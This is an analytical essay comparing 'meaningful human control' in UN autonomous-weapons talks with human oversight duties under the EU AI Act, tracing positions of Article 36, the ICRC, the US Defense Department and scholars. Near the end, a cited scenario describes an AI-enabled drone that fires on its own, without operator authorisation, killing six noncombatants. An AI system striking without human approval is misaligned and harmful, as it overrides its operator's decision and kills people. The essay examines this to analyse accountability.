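# How human control changed from a limit on lethal force to a compliance duty

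## What human control means in weapons talks and in AI law

In disarmament politics, the British NGO Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to demand that people keep real, not merely nominal, control over the use of force. The group wanted people to have this control over each individual attack, and held that any attack without it must not happen. Lawmakers have since written a similar-sounding demand into rules for civilian products. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (AI Act, 2024) requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to design it so that people can oversee it while an employer is using it. Once the company has done this and met the Act's other requirements, it may sell the software.

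A lack of human control therefore has different consequences in the two settings. Under the campaigners' rule, a commander who cannot control an attack would have to call it off, however useful it might be. Under AI law, a software company that has neglected human oversight has to add enough to fit the risk.

### Weapons talks: what to forbid

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as the Associated Press explained in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). A Group of Governmental Experts drafts possible rules for autonomous weapons.

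An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Such weapons already exist. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), gives the example of the Harpy, a munition that loiters over a wide area and strikes without a person approving the specific target. The Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a more detailed definition in September 2026. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari points out how much depends on the word "capable". A combination of weapons and other technology falls under the definition if it is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life as the result, without intervention by the person operating it. According to the United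 Nations transcript, the Group's chair confirmed this reading on the day of adoption, saying that the purpose for which engineers designed a system is irrelevant.

The chair also explained that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people give it only a category of targets and it then determines which objects in that category to strike. The definition therefore applies even when a soldier has chosen the type of target, the area and the hours of operation. It leaves open whether those choices give the soldier control over what the weapon then does.

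International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, already places duties on whoever plans or carries out an attack, meaning an act of violence against an adversary, in offence or defence. They must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage (proportionality), and they must take feasible precautions, such as checking what the target is. These duties require judgement, and a weapon cannot bear them. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), states that IHL binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". If the duties stay with people while machines select the targets, somebody has to work out how much those people must still know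 and be able to do.

Hardly any government argues against human control as such. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026 for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control important to ensuring compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL). It also said that each state should decide for itself what form that control takes, and that it saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions. Austria said that humans must always remain in control, and wanted the parties to start negotiating a protocol that would "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye had already stated for the record that the Group's references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing IHL.

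Austria wants a bright line, meaning a rule that forbids something outright once a stated condition is met, whatever the benefits. IHL already contains such rules. For instance, it prohibits the use of inherently indiscriminate weapons, and the rolling text repeats this prohibition for autonomous weapons. The open issue is whether a lack of human control should itself trigger a ban, or whether control is only a means of obeying existing rules.

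### EU product law: what to show

The AI Act belongs to a different tradition, and the EU modeled it largely on product safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that its goods meet set requirements before selling them. Regulators elsewhere mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations for AI, as Smuha noted in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, while the EU chose binding rules. The Act does not cover AI that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes, so it does not govern attacks.

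The Act's central idea is risk, which it defines as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A risk-management duty requires identifying risks and taking measures until the remaining risk is acceptable, which need not mean zero. The Act's main requirements, including risk management and human oversight, apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning those in certain listed categories. The list includes software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, because a faulty or biased system can shut people out of work.

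Two organisations, the provider and the deployer, carry most of the duties. The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in the course of its work. In the hiring case, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The applicant bears the risk but is neither provider nor deployer.

The Act uses the term "human oversight" to mean that people can monitor a high-risk system, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text, requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A system is legally presumed to comply if its provider follows harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Most of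 these standards are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. The delay was one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, which will apply to employers that use hiring systems only from 2 December 2027.

Weapons law and product law both contain bright lines and risk management, so the comparison has to be between particular rules. The AI Act has a chapter prohibiting practices that the EU considers unacceptable. The rolling text contains a good deal of risk management: testing in realistic simulations, training for operators, and measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Several of these measures would also suit a product regulation.

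### Four questions about any rule on control

Any rule that requires human control has to specify what must be controlled, who must control it and when, and what follows if that control is missing. The table compares, on these four points, the rule on attacks that Article 36 proposed and the AI Act's oversight rule as applied to a hiring system.

| Question | Rule about attacks | Rule about oversight of a hiring system |
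|---|---|---|
| Control over what? | Each individual attack | The system's operation, and the use that the employer makes of its output |
| By whom? | The people who plan, decide on and carry out the attack | Staff whom the employer assigns, with tools and instructions from the provider |
| At what moment? | When they decide to attack, and for as long as they can still intervene | At the design stage, then throughout the period of use |
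| What follows if it is missing? | The attack is unlawful, whatever its military value | The provider or the employer is in breach and risks a fine; the Act does not annul the rejection of an applicant |

The rule in the left column is a proposal that CCW parties have not adopted. The EU has enacted the rule in the right column, but it does not yet apply to hiring.

The last row matters most when the human is present but does nothing useful. Suppose an operator spends a few seconds approving each target a machine puts forward, never rejects one, and never looks at the evidence. Under the rule about attacks, this control is nominal and each of those attacks is unlawful, even those that hit a legitimate target. If a recruiter accepted every ranking in the same way, an authority applying the AI Act would ask whether the provider designed the software so that a recruiter could understand and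 question a ranking, and whether the employer chose someone with the competence, training and authority to do so. The recruiter's carelessness with a particular applicant would be evidence in that inquiry but would not settle it.

AI law also contains a ban of sorts, since a provider may not lawfully put a non-compliant high-risk system on the market. But the provider meets the condition through measures that it selects, documents and scales to the risk before the system handles its first applicant. Compliance therefore depends on the product and the organisations around it, whereas under Article 36's rule it would depend on a single event.

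### The missing words "over individual attacks"

The first of the four questions has caused trouble almost from the start. Article 36 explicitly demanded human control over individual attacks, but by 2014 the phrase was spreading "without this modifier", as UNIDIR put it, and people were using it to mean different things. Some meant control over weapon systems. Others meant control over a weapon's critical functions, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. Others continued to mean control over individual attacks.

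Whether an army is in control can depend on whether the demand for human control applies to the weapon system, its critical functions or individual attacks. Suppose an army sends a loitering munition to search a stretch of coast for six hours and strike any radar of a certain type. Engineers have tested it thoroughly, and the commander can recall it. If the demand applies to the weapon system, the army can fairly claim to be in control. If it applies to the critical functions, the army is not in control, since the munition finds and strikes the radar by itself. If it applies to individual attacks, the answer depends on whether an attack means the launch, which a commander thought about, or each strike, which nobody thought about.

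The remaining words are ambiguous too. "Meaningful" might refer to whether a person has enough time to step in. Some people think "control" requires an operator to make every critical decision, while others would accept a reliable and predictable design with no one approving each strike. In military usage, "control" also covers every step from collecting intelligence through the proportionality calculation to the decision to attack, and UNIDIR asked whether human control was equally necessary at each one. It cited the defence analyst Paul Scharre's point that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards that participants at a 2014 CCW meeting had proposed.

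UNIDIR did not think the vagueness made the term unusable. IHL already relies on terms that no treaty defines, such as "unnecessary suffering". That comparison helps to defend the word "meaningful", but it helps much less with the failure to specify what humans must control. Lawyers who disagree about how much suffering is unnecessary are at least all considering the injuries a weapon inflicts, whereas one diplomat may take human control to be about the testing programme and another about the strike, so they can sign the same sentence without having agreed on anything. UNIDIR itself advised people who use the term to say what the control is over.

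They have kept giving different answers. The US Department of Defense required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in a 2012 directive, before Article 36 coined its phrase. The GGE on LAWS wrote in December 2025 that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The ICRC's November 2026 statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), has "meaningful human control over the use of force" in its title. By late 2024, "meaningful human control" was also in use in discussions of self-driving cars and medical AI, according to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*. In those fields there is no attack for the missing words to refer to.

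### Timeline, 2013 to November 2026

Some of the dates below come from weapons talks and others from EU law. Scholars dispute whether the civilian duty in EU law came from the weapons norm.

- **2013.** Article 36 coins "meaningful human control" in a commentary on British policy. In November the CCW parties agree to hold expert meetings on autonomous weapons.
- **May 2014.** The experts meet for the first time. Many states welcome the concept as a basis for discussion; others want more work on it.
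- **2021.** The European Commission proposes an AI regulation based on levels of risk.
- **2023.** The CCW parties instruct the Group of Governmental Experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether it will be binding.
- **July and August 2024.** The EU publishes the AI Act on 12 July, and it enters into force on 1 August. In Geneva, at the Group's session in late August, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposes the rolling text.
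- **November 2024.** The rolling text includes a ban on using systems that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, as summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.
- **December 2025.** That ban is absent from the new version of the rolling text. Control is now something "needed" to ensure compliance with the law, and states "should" secure it through a list of measures.
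- **June 2026.** The European Parliament, on 16 June, and the Council, on 29 June, approve the amendment that postpones the high-risk rules, as the European Union (2026) text records.
- **4 September 2026.** The Group adopts its report by consensus. The phrase is now "control and human judgment", which Greece accepts although it told the United Nations meeting that it preferred the earlier wording. Austria later complains that a few delegations forced fundamental changes at the last minute.
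- **November 2026.** Midway through the CCW Review Conference, campaigners count supporters of a binding instrument in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 21 November the conference ends with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to binding rules.

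## Control over each attack as a limit on lethal force

### What Article 36 asked for

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised parliament that weapons "will always be under human control". But a 2011 doctrine note from his ministry described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as only a small technical step, and called this "entirely legal" so long as the controlling system had properly assessed the legal rules. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the two statements and concluded that the promise needed much more detail. Because nobody plans to field a weapon whose mission no human has defined, some human control will always exist, and a government can promise to keep it without giving anything up.

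The NGO listed what control over an individual attack would require. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, why an object has been identified as a target, the purpose of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that area. A human operator has to start the attack by a positive action. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must answer for the outcome.

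Someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, takes a positive action but has very little control. Article 36 gave this example in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for diplomats. The memo also discussed a harder case, the sensor-fused shell. A commander chooses the area the shell will search, and the shell strikes the first thing its sensors match to a signal such as the heat of a vehicle engine. That could be a tractor or a school bus. Whatever control the commander has comes largely from the small area and short search time, which make it possible to know what else is likely to be there. Article 36 feared that armies would treat better sensors as a reason to search larger areas for longer.

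Article 36 published a fuller list in 2016 in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, which drew on work with the researcher Heather Roff. It added that the machine should be predictable and reliable, and that its users should be able to understand how it works. It also held that human judgement must be timely, because information about a place becomes outdated, and that a weapon that runs for a long time may need a way for someone to stop it. It extended accountability beyond the commander to the wider system that builds and maintains the technology and supplies the information. Its rule of thumb was that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer running time always mean less control, though a large stretch of open sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land.

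### From a commander's duties to a ban

Article 36 chose the attack as its unit because the law of war already uses it. The argument runs as follows.

1. The law gives its duties to people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
2. Those people have to judge each particular attack, because distinction, proportionality and precaution all depend on its target and on the circumstances at the time. They must also be able to call it off.
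3. A machine cannot do this for them. Software that fires at a certain heat pattern is running a process, and the legal judgement belongs to the commander who foresaw what the process would do.
4. If a weapon goes on from one attack to another and no person has judged the second one, nobody has performed the duties that attach to it. This is so even if the weapon happens to hit a lawful target.
5. Nobody may therefore use a weapon in this way, and a weapon that can work in no other way has no lawful use.

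The argument is strong largely because it does not depend on how well machines will recognise tanks or civilians, so better sensors would not refute it. It also explains why commanders must judge each attack. If they judged only whole campaigns, they could approve an operation for its expected overall results even though it contained strikes that would each be unlawful on their own.

The NGO Article 36 conceded in 2013 that no existing rule expressly requires meaningful control over every attack, or expressly prohibits weapons that lack it. Britain held that existing law was sufficient. Article 36 replied that if Britain thought such weapons unlawful, it should support a treaty that said so, and if it thought them lawful, the need for a treaty was even greater. Article 36's *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014) proposed that states create a positive obligation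 to keep control over individual attacks, which would thereby prohibit systems that operate without it. At the same meeting, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported a requirement of control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

### The moral argument and the precedent of mines

Two years later, *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memo by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, called directly for a treaty against developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. Part of its legal argument is a forecast. Telling a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier who is surrendering, often depends on tone of voice and body language, and the memo predicted that machines would have difficulty reading these cues. That may well be right, but it could stop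 being right if machines improve, which makes the argument more vulnerable than Article 36's.

The memo's point about accountability is stronger. A court cannot punish a weapon, and a commander who could neither foresee nor prevent what it did would usually escape punishment too, since criminal liability for the acts of subordinates depends on having been able to prevent or punish them. If control were a legal requirement, a prosecutor could charge a commander for using a weapon without it, whether or not the weapon then did anything unlawful.

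The moral argument would apply even to a machine that never misidentified anyone. Human Rights Watch and the clinic held that people who decide to kill can feel the weight of the decision, and that empathy sometimes stops them. They argued that a machine cannot understand what a life is worth, so letting it decide who dies offends the dignity of the victim, whether soldier or civilian.

One objection to the moral argument is that artillery crews have long killed people they never saw, with little room for empathy. A defender can reply that somebody at least decided to kill whoever was at that spot. This reply is partly convincing, but it makes the moral difference depend on how specific the human decision was, which is again a matter of area and time. The moral argument also covers fewer cases than the legal one. It concerns the killing of people, so it barely applies to a machine that destroys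 an unattended radar, while the legal argument still applies if nobody judged that attack.

The memo cited two mine treaties as precedents. A 1907 Hague convention prohibited unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour after the person laying them lost control of them. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines that a victim sets off but permits those that a soldier detonates by remote control. Human Rights Watch and the clinic inferred that human control was a key factor in what states chose to ban.

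The inference is only partly right. An anti-vehicle mine also detonates with nobody in control, yet no comparable ban on such mines exists, as the ICRC (2026) points out in a position paper. If the absence of a human decision had been enough, states would have banned both kinds, but they banned only the kind that people trigger, after long experience of whom it killed. The mine treaty is therefore a better precedent for banning machines that target people than for banning every attack without human control.

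### One launch, three radars

The legal argument assumes that one can tell where one attack ends and the next begins. Suppose the loitering weapon from the earlier example, which hunts radars along a coast for six hours, carries three missiles, and the commander makes only one decision, at launch. In the first hour, the weapon destroys a radar on an empty headland. In the fourth, it destroys a second radar, which the enemy has meanwhile moved into a clinic's car park. In the sixth, it destroys a third, which the enemy has abandoned as useless.

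If the whole flight is one attack, the commander has arguably met Article 36's 2013 conditions by having information about the coast, taking a positive action and being able to answer for the result. On this reading, the limit forbids little except launching without information about the area. The reading also has no obvious stopping point, since the same reasoning would cover six days or the entire coastline. Article 36 warned in its 2016 paper that autonomy could stretch the idea of "an attack" from the tactical level towards the strategic, until the human judgement attached to it was too limited to protect anyone. National weapons reviews would not prevent this, because reviewers would be applying a test that the weapon's own autonomy had loosened.

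Still, the single-attack reading has some basis. Article 36 accepts that one attack may involve several target objects. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have declared that they assess military advantage from an attack considered as a whole. The ICRC applies this to loitering weapons launched against radars. If all the strikes serve to bring down one air-defence system, the commander may weigh the advantage of each strike in light of that aim. But the "whole" has to be a finite event with defined limits, and the commander must still count the expected harm to the clinic's patients.

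Suppose instead that each strike is an attack, and that a person must judge each one when the weapon finds its target. This rule forbids the mission as planned. The army may still send the weapon to search for six hours, but someone has to look at every radar before a missile is fired. Human Rights Watch and the clinic would reach the same result more directly, since for them control means control over the selection of targets, and here the weapon selects them. Having a person judge each strike requires a communications link, which the enemy may jam.

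The ICRC takes a position between these two. It treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. Strikes on three radars are therefore three attacks, all starting at launch. At that moment, the commander must be satisfied that any strike the weapon could make, anywhere on the coast during the six hours, would be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. No commander could be satisfied of that here if the enemy is known to move its radars. A commander might be satisfied if the weapon were limited to twenty minutes over an uninhabited headland. The ICRC admits that views on this point differ, but it cites in support the CCW's protocol on mines, which ties several rules that usually apply to attacks to the moment when a soldier lays the mine.

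Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that a commander's duty to verify a target cannot end at launch. He divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was classified. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. The duty concerns that object, so it continues until a person or machine has identified it.

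Campaigners could take this as support for keeping a person involved up to the moment of the strike, but it can also support the opposite conclusion. Sari maps which parts of verification fall to operators and which to machines. If a machine may lawfully confirm the target, an attack can be lawful even though no person ever considered the particular radar. He also stresses that the law requires only what is feasible, so an army whose link was jammed might argue that no further human check was possible. But according to the ICRC, using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. If a piloted aircraft could have spotted the clinic, the rules on precautions may have required the commander to send one.

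What the limit forbids therefore depends on how one counts attacks:

| How to count the attacks | What the commander must judge | What happens to the six-hour mission |
|---|---|---|
| One attack, from launch to the last strike | The operation as a whole, once | Allowed, unless launched blind |
| Three attacks, each judged when the weapon finds its target | Each radar, shortly before the strike | Forbidden, unless a person approves each strike |
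| Three attacks, all beginning at launch | Every strike that could occur, in advance | Forbidden as planned; a shorter and smaller mission may be lawful |

Article 36's texts do not exactly match any of these rows. The NGO thought that striking the individual vehicles of one group might be reasonable if the group was in a bounded area that the commander knew about. As the area grows, the commander knows less about it, until the commander's judgement becomes worthless. Article 36 acknowledged that the law does not fix that point. It would probably count strikes on three radars at one air base as one attack. Strikes on three radars scattered along a coast, carried out hours apart, look much more like three attacks, and a machine may not move from one attack to another by itself.

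### Attempts to fix a minimum

Critics who call "meaningful human control" vague have mostly objected to the word "meaningful". Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states had said which elements of control they require. It had always presented the phrase as a way to structure a debate, with the content to be settled later. This is a fair defence of a slogan but a weaker defence of a prohibition, because a commander cannot obey a rule whose content is still undecided.

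States have set numerical limits on weapons before. The 1907 convention set a limit of one hour. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition can detect and engage a single target object. A treaty could in principle set a maximum area, running time or number of strikes for an autonomous weapon. Negotiators would have to agree on the figures, and any figure would be too strict for some terrain and too lax for others.

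The American law professor Rebecca Crootof looked for a different kind of minimum in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016). She observed that the phrase had won broad support without any consensus about what it requires. She proposed that existing humanitarian law serve as a floor under every interpretation, so that no state's definition of meaningful human control may fall short of the rules about whom it may target and how it may conduct attacks. This excludes the reading that a human signature makes a disproportionate attack acceptable. It does not decide the case of the radars, because lawyers disagree about what humanitarian law requires of the commander at launch and so will also disagree about how high the floor is.

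In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed that the required level of human control should vary with the weapon and its use, including the mission and the surroundings, instead of seeking a single minimum. The control must be enough for the human to do three jobs: act as a fail-safe when the machine goes wrong, be someone who can bear responsibility, and ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives. At the highest level of control, a human chooses the target. At lower levels, a human approves a target that the machine has chosen, or has only a limited time to veto it, and at the lowest level no human takes part. Rules connect each kind of weapon and use to a level, and the strict levels apply by default unless states have agreed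 on an exception. The obvious candidates for an exception are systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells, because a person cannot approve each shot in time.

A requirement that varies in this way can still be a bright line. Speed limits differ between a motorway and a village street, yet an important journey does not excuse a driver who exceeds either one. Whether the requirement is a bright line depends on who sets the level of control and when. If states write the levels into a treaty, a commander who falls below the level for a given weapon and use has broken the rule, whatever the military value of the attack. Where the treaty sets no level, the default is strict control, so the six-hour radar mission would be unlawful until states had agreed on an exception for missions of that type. If each army instead decides for itself how much control suits the context, and may count military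 advantage as part of the context, the requirement is no longer a bright line. The phrase "context-appropriate", which the drafters in Geneva used for a time, is compatible with both arrangements.

Even under the stricter arrangement, states would negotiate each exception, and those with the most advanced weapons will ask for the most. With enough exceptions, the default could cover very little.

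### What the ICRC wants banned

The ICRC has called for new binding rules since 2021, and its current demand relies much less on the word "control". It wants two prohibitions, plus restrictions on all other autonomous weapons.

One prohibition would cover unpredictable weapons, whose functioning and effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC derives it from the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons, because an attack is in effect indiscriminate if the user cannot anticipate what the weapon will strike. Its main examples are weapons whose machine-learning software can change how they function after an attack has begun, and some swarms, whose combined behaviour a commander could predict only in terms of probabilities.

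The other ban would cover weapons that target people. Whether someone is a lawful target can change within seconds. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder a weapon and attack. The law protects a wounded man whether he lies still, waves incoherently or crawls towards the enemy's lines to get help. The commander cannot know at launch which of these people the weapon will encounter. Swarms of such weapons could leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on that basis. The ICRC adds that armies today use autonomous weapons mainly against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, so they would give up little if they agreed to a ban soon. It cites the precedent of blinding lasers, which states prohibited before anyone had fielded them.

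The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, from August 2026, proposes treaty language that would prohibit, in all circumstances, systems triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person and systems whose target profile represents a person. It would also limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. This would rule out targeting a civilian bus being used to carry troops, which may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon detects it. The draft report then before the Group contained neither provision, although earlier versions of the rolling text had included the limit to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC nevertheless called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027. Also in August, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General warned that the world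 was close to crossing a "moral red line", the autonomous targeting of humans by machines (Al-Monitor, 2026).

These prohibitions draw the line in a different place from Article 36. Neither covers a weapon that targets radars if its user can predict what it will do. Such a weapon would instead face limits on the area, duration and number of strikes and on use where civilians are present, and a human would have to be able to supervise it and switch it off as far as feasible. The ban on unpredictable weapons still requires someone to decide when a weapon is understood well enough. The ban on targeting people leaves much less to judgment, since an inspector can ask what triggers the weapon. But it applies to what the weapon is set to target, not to whom it kills, so under the ICRC's proposal a machine that may not target infantry could still find and destroy a tank with its crew inside.

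## Control as command, procedure and design over a weapon's life

Article 36 and the ICRC both look for human control in the attack itself or in the launch that leads to it. By then, engineers have written the software, testers have passed the weapon, and a headquarters has decided where troops may use it. Some researchers and officials think people exercise most of their control over a weapon through earlier decisions like these.

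Heather Roff, who takes this view, began helping to develop the concept of meaningful human control in 2014 with Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, who had coined the phrase. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* (2024), she wrote that academics, politicians and campaigners had misunderstood the concept. She argued that it is "a set of processes and rules, rather than physical control over weapons systems". Nobody has ever had physical control over a weapon after releasing it, be it a longbow or a nuclear missile. She added that insisting on a human finger on the trigger can do harm by favouring an unguided mortar over a more accurate system merely because a person fired the mortar.

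### Before, during and after a war

Roff and Moyes divided human control into three layers in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for CCW delegates.

The layer before a war covers design, development, purchase and training. Designers should make a weapon predictable and reliable, qualities Article 36 also listed, and transparent enough for an operator to find out why it acted as it did. It should also fail gracefully. Since predictability also depends on the surroundings, the weapon should come with limits on where troops may use it. Roff and Moyes doubted that engineers would do all this unprompted. Nobody had agreed on what form of control to build in, so people other than the engineers had to demand it.

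During a war, control belongs to the commander, who weighs a particular weapon's likely effects in a particular place against the risk of unwanted results.

Accountability comes after the event, but people who expect to answer for their decisions will make them more carefully. Roff and Moyes thought existing law on commanders might be enough, provided that courts treat autonomous weapons as tools and not as agents. Roff also compared autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that locate mines. A handler who failed to train or look after such an animal could be guilty of dereliction of duty, and so could a commander who neglected an autonomous weapon.

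The layers do not replace one another. According to Roff and Moyes, control is necessary in development and accountability because it is needed over attacks. They wrote that orders from the operational or strategic level are not enough, and that a weapon may go from one attack to the next only if a human orders it to and applies legal judgement to each attack. This requirement is the same as Article 36's demand, but it is part of a larger structure of control.

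In 2024 Roff gave that demand much less weight. She agreed that Moyes was right in principle to focus on the attack. But states must also review new weapons for legality, and she wrote that if a review finds that a weapon can be used lawfully, the level of analysis "does not necessarily matter". She thought it could be completely permissible for an autonomous aircraft to fly to given coordinates, assess the threats there, pick a munition, fire and fly home. Under the 2016 paper, that would depend on whether everything the aircraft struck was part of one attack that a human had judged. Roff is right that she and Moyes never asked for physical control, but their "processes and rules" included a rule about every single attack, and without it the concept permits a good deal more.

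### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States has built its policy around procedure since 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

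The United States dislikes the word "control". In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), the lawyer Masoud Zamani quotes its complaint that concentrating on control would "obscure rather than clarify" the real difficulties. The United States argues that computers may perform some functions better than people. If software identifies targets more accurately than a pilot does, more manual control could lead to more civilian deaths. The word "judgment" avoids this problem because people can exercise judgment by deciding to leave a task to software.

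The directive puts the formula into practice mainly through reviews. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Among other things, they verify that:

- the weapon allows appropriate human judgment;
- it completes its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise stops or asks an operator for more input;
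- its design and planned use take account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

Some weapons are exempt, such as semi-autonomous ones and systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision.

Roff argued in another paper for CCW delegates, in December 2016, that the American formula and meaningful human control are "essentially saying the same thing". Like campaigners, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual places the duties of distinction and proportionality on persons, not weapons. American doctrine also has its own notion of control, which includes "positive" control, or assurance that forces carry out authorised instructions, and "negative" control, or preventing unauthorised use. Roff saw the real dispute, under either name, as being about which tasks a commander may delegate. Britain has since combined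 the language of both. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes British defence policy as seeking meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement".

Roff is right that both formulas leave legal responsibility with people, but they differ on the loitering munition and its six-hour search for radars. Under the directive, a type of target does not count as a specific target group selected by an operator, so the munition is autonomous and needs senior approval. Officials can approve it if they are satisfied that it will keep to the coast and to the six hours, and the directive then requires no new human order before each strike. Under the 2016 paper, the munition needs a new human order before a second attack. The formulas are therefore equivalent only if one drops the rule about individual attacks, as Roff more or less did in 2024.

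On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. What counts as "appropriate" could therefore change every year. Days later, a Senate committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the formula and the review process into law, making it harder for the department to loosen them on its own. The formula has lacked a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes. The draft would add some content by requiring weapons to permit supervision by human operators, include a way to intervene or end an engagement, and keep records of how they selected targets.

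### Six deaths and a fifteen-second warning

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, illustrates the life-cycle argument with a scenario written for the Modern War Institute at West Point. An AI-enabled Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote location. It predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and prompts its operator to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deciding. With one second left, the drone fires, killing six noncombatants.

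Trabucco expects the public to ask whether the operator had meaningful human control, but she thinks this is the wrong question. She asks about the developers who set the boundaries of the drone's behaviour, and about the campaign planner who introduced it into the area and authorised it to strike in remote places. She does not settle whether their decisions count as control, and she says she is not claiming that all the stages together constitute meaningful human control.

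Her criterion is that control has to affect how the system behaves. By that standard, the developers had a great deal of control. Someone decided what the drone would do without an answer from the operator, or failed to decide, and so it fired when no answer came. If the developers had made it hold its fire, the strike would not have happened, however slow the operator was. They also shaped what the operator saw. Trabucco points out that people may respond differently to a 95 per cent probability that a target is an enemy than to a one-in-twenty chance that it is not.

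Testers have some control over a weapon if their results can delay its entry into service. They could have tested the drone with a hesitant operator and seen it fire without approval, but if they could only report this, they had no control over the drone.

The campaign planner decided where the drone could strike. A place fifteen seconds' drive from people's homes is not very remote, and the planner could have demanded a wider margin. Trabucco does not specify where the six people were, which affects how much this matters. If they were in the vehicle, the main failure was misidentifying them as enemy forces, and the developers and testers had more influence over that than the planner did. If they were bystanders, the planner's idea of a remote area looks much worse.

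All these decisions affected the strike, so the operator's fifteen seconds are not the only part that matters. But the developers, testers and planner were deciding about a type of strike, and none of them knew about this vehicle. An essay for the Hoover Institution holds that human control is greatest during political decisions, design and early research, and smallest when the weapon is in use. That is true of the options people have, since a designer can leave out a capability altogether. But people know more about the target and who is nearby as the strike gets closer. Proportionality and precaution depend on that knowledge, so early decisions cannot fully replace late ones.

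Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that humans should keep making the late decisions. In Afghanistan in 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers whose radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI might have spotted contradictions in his information. But he still wants a human to make the lethal decision in close ground combat, where a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and no designer can settle which years in advance. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work on the open ocean or at high altitude.

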